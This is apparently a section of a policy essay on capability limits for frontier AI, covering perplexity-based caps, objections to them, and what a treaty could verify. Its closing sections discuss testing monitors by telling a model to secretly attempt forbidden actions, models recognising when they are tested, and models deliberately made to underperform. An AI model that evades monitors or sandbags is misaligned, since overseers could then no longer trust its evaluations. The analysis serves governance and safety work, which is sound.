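Another approach is to limit how capable AI becomes, regardless of the resources used to train it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

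This proposal would end its limits through a chain of verified conditions. Each limit would stay in force until its condition was met, and then a higher limit would replace it. Unlike the steps in North Korea's chain, these steps would not require a rival to go first, though each laboratory would still worry about falling behind the others.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

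Log-perplexity = mean of −ln(p)

A lower log-perplexity is better. Researchers also call it *pretraining loss*, because it measures the model after *pretraining*, the stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use log-perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, where a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, but he says he does not know what those abilities will be.

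Pachocki's limit would hold until people reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's main methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, so the milestone would require new methods as well as more use of the old ones.

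Perplexity has one clear advantage over ordinary tests, which stop tracking progress once models score near the maximum. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Scores much above 93 percent are impossible without cheating, because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. A treaty that capped MMLU scores would have been useless within five years. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that pretraining loss has kept falling over this period and remains a good guide to progress.

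Davidmanheim (2026) objects in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that perplexity per token can't be compared directly between companies, because Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its figure. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, each with a loss of 1.3 per word. If one uses 1.3 tokens per word, its loss per token is 1.0. If the other uses 1.6, its loss per token is 0.81, and it looks much closer to a limit of 0.7. Inspectors could fix this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

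### Kaplan's reply

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's loss figures, but raised more serious problems with using loss as the basis for a limit. One is that loss does not depend on *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and write code.

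This leaves out a lot, as OpenAI's own models show. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 comes from Lorica, and the other figures come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

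A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. It also would not have distinguished GPT-4o from o3, though they were 22 points apart.

Kaplan also thinks that a company could easily evade the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. And if only pretraining were limited, companies would focus more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behaviour that people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI development more dangerous.

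In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores did, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held elsewhere, ten years under a cap would allow about five years' worth of normal progress. Ivanov doubts that the result will apply neatly to the leading companies. A cap would give them a strong incentive to work harder on the other stages of training, so progress could be faster than this estimate.

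These are strong objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan would add the model's overall capability after all its training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much it speeds up AI research. With those additions, the two companies' chief scientists are fairly close on what to measure. They have not published a number for the first limit or named anyone to enforce it.

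Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed five principles for American legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI in an accelerating loop (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Kaplan suggests combining his measurements with another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period after each new model finishes training, during which a company would not use frontier-advancing internal models to develop stronger AI. This is a short fixed term that restarts with every model. It slows development without requiring anyone to forecast when AI will be safe, but a company could complete the waiting period and learn very little from it.

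### What could a clause measure now?

These proposals track three variables: how capable AI is, how good the methods for making it safe are, and how well governments can check compliance. These can change independently. Safety methods could mature while verification was still poor, leaving honest governments ready to proceed but unable to know whether others were being careful. A clause that names only one variable could end the agreement regardless of the other two.

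Capability is the easiest to measure. Researchers can rank models fairly well with a combined index, pretraining loss or METR's measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. None of these measures establishes which score is dangerous. A limit also requires evidence of what a model cannot do, which these measures mostly don't provide. Several companies justify releasing a model by pointing to an upper bound on its risk, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that tests hard enough to supply such a bound are disappearing. It suggests unsolved research problems as one replacement. A model that fails to solve them is probably below some level of capability, but a model's success may come too late to serve as a warning.

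There is no accepted unit for measuring the maturity of safety methods. Inspectors could test one part, monitoring, by telling a model to secretly attempt forbidden actions and counting how often the monitors notice. If the monitors caught all of 300 independent attempts, the inspectors could be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than 1 in 100 (the usual estimate of the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of attempts). That holds only if the model tries as hard in the test as it would elsewhere. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, so a good result may become weaker evidence each year. A treaty could require such tests, but it would be unwise to let a good score alone end a restriction.

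Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors verifying compliance have a reasonable chance of finding a large data centre and checking how it is used. Governments could estimate that chance by hiding a few clusters from one another's inspectors in an agreed exercise. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access because remote checks are not yet reliable.

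Research would be the hardest activity to monitor, because a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to watch perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. Even a perplexity limit would be hard to check, because inspectors would have to run each company's unreleased models on a text the company had never seen and establish that the company had not deliberately made them perform worse.
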